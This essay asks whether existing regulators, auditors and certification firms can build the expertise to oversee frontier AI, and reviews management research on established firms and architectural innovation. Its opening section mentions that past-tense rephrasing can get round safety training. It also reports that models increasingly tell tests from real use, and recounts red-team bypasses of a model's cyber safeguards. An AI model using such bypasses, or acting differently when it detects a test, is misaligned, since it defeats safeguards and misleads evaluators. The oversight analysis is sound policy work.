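# Can existing institutions rebuild expertise fast enough to oversee frontier AI?

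## Who oversees frontier AI, and what must they know?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time, together with the agents that developers build on it. A few companies make it, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States, followed by Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Overseeing it means finding out what the models can do and how their makers handle them, deciding whether that is acceptable, and intervening when it is not. Much of this work falls to regulators, auditors and engineering firms that developed their expertise in aircraft, medicines, company accounts or electrical goods. Whether they can build expertise in AI fast enough depends partly on what they need to know.

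### A technology that nobody specifies in advance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier AI as long as its performance is no more than a year behind the best across a broad set of capability tests. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, because better ones have appeared.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a vast collection of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections whenever its output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. They then connect it to other software, such as a chat window,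 a filter for harmful requests or a web browser. An AI agent is a model with such tools that can pursue a goal over many steps, creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human supervision.

Developers don't program a model's abilities one by one, so they have to discover them afterwards. They do this through model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

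Engineers of conventional software, such as a program for railway signals, write down what the program must do and write code to match, so an inspector can compare the two. A system that identifies animal species from photographs learns from data instead, as general-purpose models do, but it has one job, and a tester can count how often it gets that job wrong. A general-purpose model has no full specification to check against and no single job to score. Testers also can't list beforehand every rewording of a harmful request that might get round its safety training. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who found that merely rephrasing such a request in the past tense could be enough.

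Good benchmark scores can also mislead. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave outside it. Systems in older safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable figure for the chance that a frontier model will behave in a particular harmful way.

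For an overseer, a new AI paradigm is a change in how developers build or use AI that is large enough to make existing checks fit badly. The largest such change was the move from specified programs and single-purpose systems to general-purpose models, and smaller shifts have followed within general-purpose AI. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then found that letting a model compute for longer while it answers can make it considerably more capable, and a training threshold does not capture that gain.

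### The overseers

Governments work through two kinds of body. The first is regulators, which have legal powers. The European Commission is responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers are due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary with the same title as the review it discusses. Congress has given no American agency an equivalent power over models, and the Department of Commerce has instead used export controls, which restrict the technology that may reach foreigners.

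Government testing institutes, by contrast, mostly study and advise. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and their safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the commerce secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST. It took its present name in the second half of 2026. Germany is also planning an institute, which will build on its federal cybersecurity office and its network regulator. LawAI, a legal research group, contrasts the still unsettled German mandate with the Seoul Statement of Intent, an international text on the role of such institutes. Under that text, they exist to help with safety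 research, testing and guidance, none of which includes the power to stop anything.

Independent evaluators are separate from both AI developers and the government. METR measures how much AI agents can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, Transluce builds tools for inspecting models, and AVERI works on how to audit AI developers. Accounting firms also belong in this group because they know how to examine companies that have an incentive to present themselves favourably.

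An audit covers more than a model evaluation. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can trust the claims or know that the organisation meets a standard. An evaluation might measure how well a model writes malicious code, while an audit would also examine whether the company tested the version it sells, who could overrule the safety team, and how well the company guards the model against theft. Auditors need access to confidential material for this, because an outsider can rarely tell from public documents under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened a bad result.

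The third group is engineering and certification firms: UL Solutions in the United States, which tests products for safety; the German TÜV companies, which inspect machinery and vehicles; and the Norwegian firm DNV, which classifies ships. Much of their business is conformity assessment, a formal check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. In the EU, for example, the maker of a higher-risk medical device takes it to a notified body, an organisation that a member country has designated to do these checks. Conformity assessment works best when the requirements are precise and the product doesn't change after inspection. Frontier AI fits neither condition well, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, or to the software around it, can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. These firms know the parts of older products and how those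 parts fit together, but it is uncertain how much of either kind of knowledge applies to frontier AI.

### Five tasks, and one model that went through them

Any overseer of frontier AI has to set requirements, obtain information, test models, judge the results and act on them. In June 2026, a single model went through all five steps in about a month, though not in that order.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

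**Setting requirements.** A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, then design a voluntary process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model fell under the framework. The administration reportedly finished the framework only in August and did not publish it, so there was no public threshold when Fable 5 came out. Setting one takes people who know what attackers lack today, people who know which measurable model abilities would supply it, and lawyers who can write the rule. Agencies tend to have the first and third groups but not the second. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes argue that agencies have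 plenty of specialists in finance, food or energy but need many more AI engineers working beside them. Both men work for Norm Ai, an AI company, and want rules that make AI easier to adopt, but their diagnosis is common.

**Obtaining information.** An overseer has to know exactly what to ask for. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Without such a version, testers learn how often a model refuses but much less about what it could do if it stopped refusing. The information that mattered about Fable 5 came from researchers at another company, Amazon, who had found a way past the safeguards. When they used it, the model identified several software vulnerabilities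 and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The British institute was testing the same safeguards. Its red team, whose testers act as adversaries, got past some of them within hours and made further progress over two more days (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When a tester fails to draw out a dangerous ability, either the model lacks it or the tester wasn't skilled enough, and it takes experience to know which. The testing methods are also still in draft. In November 2026 the American centre asked for comments, until February 2027, on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, which is close to what everyone in the Fable 5 dispute was arguing about.

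Anthropic ran Amazon's examples through older and weaker models, including one from a Chinese developer. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, and the company concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave a very different account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its own reading, but the comparison with weaker models is at least the right kind of evidence, because it helps show what an attacker would gain. No shared scale existed to settle the disagreement. Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.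 The draft would score a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Even with a good scale, someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much, which is only partly a technical question.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the government placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. To foresee an effect like that, officials have to know how companies deliver models to users, which is a different skill from testing them. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, the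 American centre tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

### What expertise cannot supply

Even an expert overseer may achieve little if it lacks legal authority, resources or the political will to use them.

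The government's weak point in June was its legal authority. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found export-control law a strained fit for an order of this kind. The more natural route would have been a listed control category for trained models, but the administration had rescinded the rule creating that category in May 2025. The executive order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, describes the result as a licensing regime without explicit backing from Congress. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports part of Conner's case. Two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Such pressure can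 substitute for legal authority for a while, but it gives companies no rule to plan around. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement arbitrary and after the fact.

CAISI has testers and access to unreleased models, but it cannot order a developer to do anything, and any improvements that result from its agreements are voluntary. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so no outside body can build its own copy to study, and all of them depend on developers for access.

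A government's willingness to oversee AI can change much faster than its knowledge of AI. In May 2026 Trump withdrew a draft of the executive order hours before the signing, over concerns that it would slow American firms in their race with China, as Just Security recounts. He signed a version in early June, and within two weeks his government had forced a model off the market. Officials are unlikely to have learned enough about AI in those few weeks to explain the change. By autumn the government's attitude had shifted again. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described CAISSI as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Two former officials said that the government had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence the findings, while others hoped that being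 closer to the president would bring the centre more money.

A knowledgeable, well-funded overseer can also fail through capture, the drift towards serving the interests of those it oversees. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel, describes three forms. Materialist capture works through money and the prospect of jobs. Cultural capture happens when officials come to identify with the industry or defer to its standing. Information capture happens when a regulator bases its decisions on evidence selected by the regulated firm, because the regulator cannot produce its own. Expertise directly protects against information capture, since an official who can run the test need not rely on the company's result. It does much less against the other two forms and may even make them worse, because the people who understand frontier AI best mostly work for the companies that build it,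 or have done so, or could.

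## Why do established firms fail when a product's architecture changes?

Management researchers have long studied whether an organisation can carry its expertise from one technology to the next, mostly by looking at manufacturers. They call an organisation an incumbent if it is already established in a field and its skills and routines date from an earlier technology. A manufacturer's mistakes are easier to study than a regulator's because a manufacturer that misjudges a new technology loses sales.

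*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) begins with established firms that lost badly to products containing hardly any new science. The usual explanation did not cover these failures. Researchers at the time placed innovations on a single scale from incremental to radical. Incremental innovation refines an existing design and tends to strengthen the firms that already make it. Radical innovation rests on different scientific and engineering principles, and it often gives newcomers a chance to compete.

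Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier, but in the mid-1970s competitors brought out much smaller and more reliable machines. Although Xerox had invented the core technologies and had enormous experience in the industry, it took almost eight years of missteps and false starts to put a competitive product on the market, and it lost half its market share in that time. RCA had a similar experience with radios. In the mid-1950s its engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio using technologies in which the company was already accomplished, but RCA saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony, then small and fairly new, entered the American market with such a radio. RCA struggled to match Sony's radios, even though Sony made them for many years with technology licensed from RCA.

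Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, compared many cases in which a new technology threatened established firms and found that most of the firms took part in the technology, often from a leading position. Ignorance of the technology therefore cannot explain failures like these. IBM, for example, was years ahead in developing RISC, a simpler and faster processor design, but Sun Microsystems beat it to market by three years with a RISC workstation.

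### Parts and the links between them

Henderson and Clark's explanation depends on a distinction between a product's components and its architecture. A component is a physically distinct part that performs a well-defined function and embodies a core design concept, the basic idea of how to perform that function. A room fan's components are its blade, motor, guard, control system and housing. One of its core design concepts is the use of an electric motor to turn the blade. The fan's architecture is the way these components work together to move air.

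Designing a fan therefore takes component knowledge, which concerns the separate parts and how each works, and architectural knowledge, which concerns how the parts fit together and affect one another. An innovation can make either kind obsolete, or both, or neither:

| | Same links between the parts | New links between the parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Same ideas behind the parts** | Incremental: a better blade or a more powerful motor for a ceiling fan | Architectural: a portable fan |
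| **New ideas behind the parts** | Modular: a digital dialling device in place of an analogue one in a telephone | Radical: central air conditioning |

An architectural innovation changes the links between a product's parts but leaves the ideas behind those parts largely intact. A company that makes large ceiling fans, with the motor hidden from view and insulated against noise, would face this kind of change if it started making portable fans. A portable fan has much the same blade, motor and controls, but the motor sits in the room beside the blade, and the smaller size creates new trade-offs between the motor, the dimensions of the blade and the amount of air it can move. Even the weight of the housing may now affect how well the blade performs. Central air conditioning would be a different kind of change, because it would require compressors, refrigerants and whole technical disciplines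 that the company has never needed.

The parts themselves may change somewhat. An architectural innovation often starts with a new size or some other secondary feature of one component, which then interacts differently with the rest. Henderson and Clark also treat the four categories as matters of degree, so an innovation can be more or less architectural. *From Manufacturing to Design* (Lenfle and Baldwin, 2007), an essay on Clark's research co-written by one of his later collaborators, reports that an anonymous reviewer suggested the table late in their work. The table added a category that they had to name and define, which is why modular innovation gets only a brief example from telephones.

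### How architectural knowledge becomes routine

When a technology is new, nobody knows which arrangement of parts will prevail. Early cars ran on petrol, electricity or steam, had steering wheels or tillers, and had wooden or metal bodies. Manufacturers have to learn about different components and ways of combining them. Eventually the industry settles on a dominant design, a set of basic choices that engineers no longer reconsider with each new model. For cars, these included a petrol engine, a transmission and drive train to connect it to the wheels, and a frame to carry it. Firms then compete by improving the parts and stop investing in knowledge of other arrangements.

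Established firms build what they know about how a product's parts fit together into the way they work. For example, a fan company sets up a motor group and a blade group that report to the same supervisor and meet every week, because motors and blades affect each other closely. The weekly meeting is a form of architectural knowledge, since it exists because somebody once learned about that interaction. Informal channels carry such knowledge too, as when an engineer always calls the same colleague about a certain kind of problem.

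Engineers also learn what information they can ignore. Those who design the fan's controls may find that they need to know a lot about the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials. This learned habit of attending to some information and ignoring the rest is an information filter. Any organisation that receives more information than it can study needs such filters, and they work well as long as the ignored information is unimportant.

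Problem-solving habits develop in much the same way. If designers have usually made fans quieter by changing how the motor and the housing interact, they will check that interaction first when another fan is noisy instead of reconsidering every possible cause.

These routines are efficient because people can use them without thinking, which Henderson and Clark compare to riding a bicycle. Component knowledge remains explicit because engineers are constantly trying to improve the components, but architectural knowledge becomes implicit, and a firm can rely on it without being able to say what it is. In the 1970s, one carmaker's engineers used their traditional methods to design a bonnet in a new high-strength steel, which allowed thinner and lighter panels. In tests, the bonnets shook in resonance with the engine. The engineers then realised that their methods had worked for ordinary steel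 without anyone knowing quite why.

### Recognising the change and rebuilding the knowledge

An incumbent facing an architectural innovation needs time to recognise what kind of change it is, and then more time to build the architectural knowledge it lacks.

A firm can more easily recognize that it lacks the necessary knowledge when an innovation is radical. A fan maker will almost certainly notice that it does not know how to build a compressor. When the parts are familiar, its engineers can reasonably believe that they understand the new product. The motor and blade groups keep meeting every week. They may be discussing the wrong things, and might not find out until a design fails badly or behaves unexpectedly. They have probably learned to disregard the kind of evidence that could have warned them earlier, and when they do notice it, they tend to fit it into the patterns they know.

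When jet engines arrived, established aircraft makers correctly saw that they lacked expertise in the new component, the engine itself. They expected the consequences for the airframe to be important but straightforward, and did not understand how a jet engine would change the interactions between the engine and the rest of the plane. Henderson and Clark name this failure as one of the factors behind Boeing's rise to leadership of the industry.

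Once a firm has recognised the change, it must stop refining a settled design and start searching among unsettled ones, which many organisations find difficult. Newcomers also have to learn the new architecture, but they can organise themselves around it from the beginning. The incumbent starts with channels, filters and habits that are only partly right. Much of what its engineers know still applies, but some of it now misleads them, and they can't easily tell which. Replacing all the old routines would be expensive and cause friction inside the company, so managers are tempted to modify them instead. To do that well, they would need to know which routines depend on the old architecture, but that knowledge has become implicit.

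### The evidence from chip-making machines

Clark had formed the idea in his research on cars and ceramics. To see whether it held elsewhere, Henderson and Clark studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that chipmakers use to print circuit patterns on silicon. These firms were much smaller than those in cars and ceramics, and their technology changed much faster.

The chipmaker coats a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical. Light shines through a patterned mask and changes the chemical wherever it lands. After stripping away the exposed chemical, the chipmaker can etch the bare areas or deposit material on them. A chip may need as many as twenty rounds, and each layer has to line up precisely with the one below. The aligner positions the mask over the wafer and holds both still during the exposure.

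During two years of fieldwork, the researchers gathered development costs and sales revenue for every aligner project from 1962, when work began on the first commercial machine, to 1986. Between March 1987 and May 1988 they interviewed more than a hundred people, including, where possible, the senior design engineer on each project and a senior marketing executive at each firm. Most interviews lasted about two hours. The researchers then sent their draft histories to the interviewees and to others who knew the firms well, and discussed their accuracy by telephone.

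Over those years the basic ideas behind optical aligners hardly changed. All of them used visible light, a device to form the mask's image, an alignment system and a mechanism to hold the mask and wafer. The way these parts worked together changed four times, and each time a different company took the lead. The table shows each leader's share of cumulative sales up to 1986 and how the previous generation's leader did.

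| Generation | How it prints the pattern | Leader | Preceding leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | The mask touches the wafer and casts a shadow on it | Cobilt, 44% | None |
| Proximity aligner | A small gap separates the mask from the wafer | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, no share listed |
| Scanner | Mirrors scan the mask's image across the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | A lens projects the image onto one part of the wafer after another | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
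| Second-generation stepper | The machine realigns at each site and has larger lenses | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

These shares are rough. Firms were still selling all five kinds of machine in 1986, and the second-generation stepper was at an early stage, so its figures could have changed a good deal. The account of the earliest years also seems inconsistent. According to it, Kulicke and Soffa, the maker of the first successful aligner, held nearly all of a very small market for nine years from 1965, yet Kasper Instruments, a younger firm, held about half the market for contact aligners by 1973.

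The turnover at the top is still clear. Utterback wrote that no leader of one generation figured prominently in the next, which slightly overstates it, since Canon kept a fifth of the market for scanners. In nearly every case, the established firm invested heavily in the next generation but had very little success with it.

### Kasper, Perkin-Elmer and GCA

Henderson and Clark describe Kasper's case in the most detail. The company began in 1968 and employed several highly skilled designers. In its first five years, these designers reduced the smallest feature that its contact aligners could print from fifteen microns to five (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre).

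Contact aligners pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Leaving a small gap between them, known as proximity printing, avoided this and produced more usable wafers, but the light spread as it crossed the gap and made the image less sharp. In 1973 Kasper introduced the first contact aligner that could also work with a gap. Nearly half the machines it sold from 1974 onwards had this feature, but customers rarely used it. Kasper's sales declined steadily until it left the industry in 1981, and proximity printing became widespread only after Canon brought out its own machine.

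Contact and proximity aligners differed mainly in the mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer, which must be parallel during the exposure. A contact aligner presses them together, which makes them relatively easy to keep parallel. The mechanism only has to separate them while the machine lines them up, so its accuracy has very little effect on the printed pattern. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height, and exactly parallel, without the wafer to rest against. Its performance depends as much on its connections to the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper's engineers thought of the proximity aligner as a modified contact aligner, so they altered the existing mechanism slightly and managed the project as a routine addition to the product line.

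Kasper's customers complained that its new machines were inaccurate. A misaligned pattern could result from a fault in the gap-setting mechanism or from distortions introduced while the customer processed the wafer. Processing had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners, so Kasper blamed it for many of the complaints and spent very little time on the mechanism, which it was sure was adequate. Henderson and Clark attribute this to Kasper's reliance on an information filter that had served it well for years, rather than to negligence.

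When Canon's proximity aligner appeared, a team at Kasper examined it and called it "merely a copy" of a Kasper machine. The two looked alike and had the same components. The team judged Canon's machine by the criteria that Kasper had drawn from its experience with contact printing and used for its own aligners. Those criteria gave no weight to the gap-setting mechanism, so the team missed Canon's most important improvement.

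Perkin-Elmer lost its lead through a subtler error. Its engineers compared their scanners with the new steppers and accurately forecast how the individual components of both would improve, but they did not foresee how those improvements would interact. Better light-sensitive chemicals and better lenses together gave the stepper a decisive advantage.

GCA, which took the lead from Perkin-Elmer, also began by calling its successor's machine, Nikon's stepper, a copy. It later fully recognised the threat but still could not respond, so it is the best evidence that rebuilding expertise is a separate problem from recognising the threat. GCA had organised its engineers by component, and communication between departments followed the structure of its first-generation machine. Nikon had changed how the optical system fitted into the rest of the aligner. Few GCA engineers were responsible for such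 interactions, so few were well placed to work out what Nikon had done, even while their colleagues were pushing individual components to their limits.

### Changes that enhance or destroy competence

Four years before this study appeared, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson had classified technological discontinuities by their effect on a firm's skills. A discontinuity is an advance so large that no improvement in the scale, efficiency or design of the older technology can keep it competitive. *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) quotes their definitions. A competence-enhancing discontinuity builds on existing know-how, while a competence-destroying one requires new skills, abilities and knowledge to develop and produce the product. The paper gives the electronic calculator as an example of the second type. Electronic calculators devalued the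 technical skills of companies that made electromechanical ones, and were so reliable that those companies' repair services lost their value too.

Tushman and Anderson tested the idea on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers. They expected competence-enhancing changes to strengthen existing firms, with fewer newcomers and more exits. They expected competence-destroying changes to bring in more newcomers and drive out more of the established firms. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, the results supported the basic hypotheses. However, the evidence on competence-destroying changes came only from cement and minicomputers, because the airlines had no such change.

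Henderson and Clark argue that an architectural innovation both builds on a firm's existing knowledge and undermines it. Canon's aligner preserved most of the value of Kasper's knowledge about aligner components but destroyed much of the value of its knowledge about how they connect. A Kasper manager who asked whether the change built on existing know-how could truthfully have answered yes and wrongly concluded that the company was safe. Tushman and Anderson tracked firms entering and leaving several industries, so their result is broader but reveals little about what went wrong inside any one company. Henderson and Clark's aligner study shows how engineers reached particular bad decisions, but only within a single small industry.

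Both approaches treat the loss of old skills as at most part of the explanation. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two upheavals in anticancer drug discovery, adds that a firm's research performance also depends on its access to the new competence. Kasper had little such access. It could buy or inspect a Canon aligner, but only Canon's designers knew why the machine worked so well.

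### Other explanations, and the problem of hindsight

Henderson and Clark attribute Kasper's end only partly to architectural innovation. The company also struggled to design an accurate automatic alignment system and run a high-volume factory, and its top management changed several times in the late 1970s. Other factors contributed to the decline of Perkin-Elmer and GCA too. Even the proximity aligner was not a purely architectural innovation, because it needed a more accurate and stable gap-setting mechanism, which required new component knowledge. Henderson and Clark still think the missing architectural knowledge mattered more. The complaints and the verdict on Canon's machine support that judgement, but they don't show how much of the lost business each cause explains.

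Economists have a simpler theory, in which incumbents fail because they have less reason to try. A company that already earns money from the old product gains less by replacing it than a newcomer does. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, tested this theory against the organisational one with statistical data on the aligner industry. As the economists would expect, established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental innovation. But when incumbents did try to exploit radical innovation, their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers'. Incentives therefore explain part of the pattern, and a real difference in ability remains. (Her use of "radical" for an industry whose major shifts the earlier article had classed as architectural suggests that the four categories are hard to keep apart in practice.)

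Office politics may also have played a part. Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel, whose work Utterback draws on, found that threatened firms kept investing in old products even after sales had begun to fall rapidly. They attributed this to decision-makers whose skills and influence depended on the old product. Engineers at Kasper had the same kind of reason to call a rival's machine a copy. Either an information filter or a wish to protect their standing could have led them to that verdict, and the published account of the case does not distinguish between the two.

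Another weakness of the theory is that its evidence consists of failures explained after the event. By 1987 the people Henderson and Clark interviewed knew which machines had won, so checking the drafts with them could correct dates and technical details but could not remove the hindsight they all shared. Henderson and Clark also chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of incumbents hurt by architectural change, so we cannot use its record to estimate how often such changes hurt incumbents in general. Their classification is not circular, though, because for each generation they identify which relationships between components had become critical, and an engineer could check that without knowing who sold the most machines. A stricter test would be to classify an innovation as architectural before the outcome was known, and then see whether it hurt incumbents.

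The same industry shows how badly a convincing explanation can do as a forecast. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, examined why experts had been predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977. Their reasoning began with a standard formula for the smallest feature that an aligner can print:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the lens, the light-sensitive chemical and other details of the process. In the late 1970s experts believed that k was about 1, that the aperture could not usefully exceed about 0.167, and that the shortest practical wavelength of light was about 0.24 microns. Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives a limit of about 1.4 microns. Chipmakers would soon need finer patterns, so experts thought X-rays or electron beams would have to take over before the end of the 1980s.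 IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography.

The formula was correct, but the numbers that experts put into it changed. Chipmakers learned to work with a smaller margin of error in focusing, which allowed apertures as large as 0.50, and better chemicals and process control brought k down to about 0.5 under controlled conditions. With those values the formula gives 0.24 microns, a sixth of the supposed limit. The old figure for the aperture had come partly from the scanner, the leading machine of the time, whose mirrors were very hard to enlarge. The stepper used a different kind of lens and did not have this restriction, so experts had mistaken a limit of one architecture for a limit of physics. Henderson points out that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, analysts could have argued persuasively that optical lithography had run out of usable wavelengths, and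 nobody would have had reason to doubt them.

The theory's scope is also uncertain. Henderson and Clark assume that a firm's knowledge comes to mirror the structure of its product, which they describe as an approximation. They also assume that this knowledge is hard to change once it is embedded in routines, and they leave it to later research to find out how far firms can avoid this. Lenfle and Baldwin think that the theory almost certainly does not hold everywhere. They point to buildings, whose designers have kept finding new ways to combine floors, windows and doors, although the ideas of these parts have been stable for hundreds of years. Because these designers regularly rearrange familiar parts, their knowledge of how the parts fit together stays in use, whereas Kasper's engineers had spent five years perfecting a single arrangement.

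## When do established firms adapt, and what does it take?

The aligner makers are too few to show how often established firms fail, but larger samples show that they adapt fairly often. This matters because if established organisations almost never mastered a new technology, there would be little point in asking today's overseers to learn about AI. Histories of individual companies suggest what helped them adapt.

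### Who introduces radical innovations?

Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tested the common belief that established firms rarely introduce radical innovations. They pointed out that most of the evidence for this belief came from case studies of specialised products, such as aligners and medical imaging machines. Their study started from a list of innovations instead of a list of failed companies.

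Chandy and Tellis began with 49 categories of consumer durables and office products that each sold more than a million units in 1994. They searched histories and old periodicals for the most significant innovations in these categories since 1850. They found 93, and reliable information on 64 of them. Three experts scored each innovation from one to nine on how much its core technology differed from the previous generation's, and on how much more it offered customers. Chandy and Tellis called an innovation radical if it averaged at least five on both scales, and 53 did. They then identified the first company to sell each radical innovation, and counted that company as an incumbent if it was making or selling the previous generation of products at the time.

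Newcomers introduced 53 per cent of the radical innovations and incumbents 47 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Newcomers introduced 73 per cent of those that came before the Second World War, but incumbents introduced 74 per cent of those that came after it. Chandy and Tellis suggest that the later technologies were more complex, which favoured firms with large financial and technical resources. Many large companies also split into autonomous divisions after the war, and a division with no old sales to lose had less reason to resist a new product. Chandy and Tellis had no precise measures of these factors and describe this part of their work as exploratory.

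The sample is small. The study's percentages imply that incumbents introduced about 17 of 23 post-war innovations, all in categories that still sold well in 1994. More seriously, the study counts which firms reached the market first, not which were still there ten years later. Kasper's early start in proximity printing, for example, helped it little. In *When innovations threaten the organizational model*, Gans (2016) reports from Henderson's research that an incumbent that was first with a new aligner architecture won only 7 per cent of the market on average.

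Chandy and Tellis also counted only innovations with a substantially different core technology, which excludes purely architectural innovations, where familiar parts fit together in a new way. Their result is good evidence that incumbents can develop and launch a radical product, but much weaker evidence about how they cope with architectural change.

### Testing the theory of disruption

The best-known account of how good companies fail is *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), by Harvard professor Clayton Christensen. He argued that managers who listen to their customers and invest in their business may, by doing so, ignore a rival with a disruptive innovation. The rival's product is worse by the usual measures and at first appeals only to a small group of customers. Meanwhile, the incumbents improve their own product beyond what most customers need. The rival's product eventually becomes good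 enough for most customers and displaces the incumbents' product.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined this theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had cited as examples of disruption. According to the same journal's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, they interviewed and surveyed 79 industry experts about how well each case fitted four key elements of the theory.

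*The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later account from inside the project, reports that only seven cases, or 9 per cent, matched every part of the theory. In about 30 per cent of the cases, the industry's leaders had not been steadily improving their products. In nearly 80 per cent, the improvements never went beyond what mainstream customers wanted. In almost 40 per cent, the incumbents lacked the capabilities to respond, and in almost 40 per cent, no disruptive newcomer displaced them.

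The test was demanding. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) calls it a very literal reading of Christensen and lists only 17 cases in which improvement had exceeded customers' needs, so no more than 17 could have passed, however well they fitted the rest of the theory. The experts were also judging in hindsight, like the people Henderson and Clark interviewed.

The individual elements are more useful than the total for judging whether incumbents can adapt. Incumbents avoided displacement in almost two-fifths of the cases, even though the theory's own advocates had picked them. But some incumbents lacked the capabilities to respond, which is a reason for caution. They include postal services faced with email, and it is hard to see what a more alert postal manager could have done.

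Gans distinguishes disruption that starts with customers' preferences from disruption that starts with a product's architecture. He considers the second kind more dangerous, because a company can often respond to the first by buying the newcomer or licensing its technology. BlackBerry, for example, quickly added a touch screen and a better web browser after Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, but to compete it would have had to completely redesign how it made phones. Some incumbents did survive such changes, which Gans attributes to an integrated organisation, ownership of something customers value, or a strong corporate identity. His main examples are Canon, the typesetting firm Mergenthaler Linotype, and Fujifilm.

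### Canon's teams

Most aligner makers organised their engineers around the components of the existing machine. According to Gans, Canon instead had close-knit teams with a wide range of skills and experience of every generation of the technology, and it invested in several generations at once. Its engineers could therefore imagine a different arrangement of the parts. Canon was usually a few years behind its competitors with each new machine, but used the delay to study what they had done.

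Henderson and Clark's figures show that Canon's market share fell from 67 per cent for proximity aligners to 21 per cent for scanners, which contradicts Gans's claim that Canon maintained its share throughout these changes. Canon stayed in the industry but lost its lead, as the other firms did. Gans comes close to this view when he concludes that the companies that survive best are unlikely to be the leading players.

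Canon's other businesses may also have helped it survive. Its copier business was strong enough that Kodak formed an alliance with Canon in 1988, and a company with several sources of income can survive a weak generation of aligners for longer than one that makes only aligners. The case is therefore evidence that integrated teams help a firm stay in an industry, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to Canon's survival.

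### Mergenthaler's fonts

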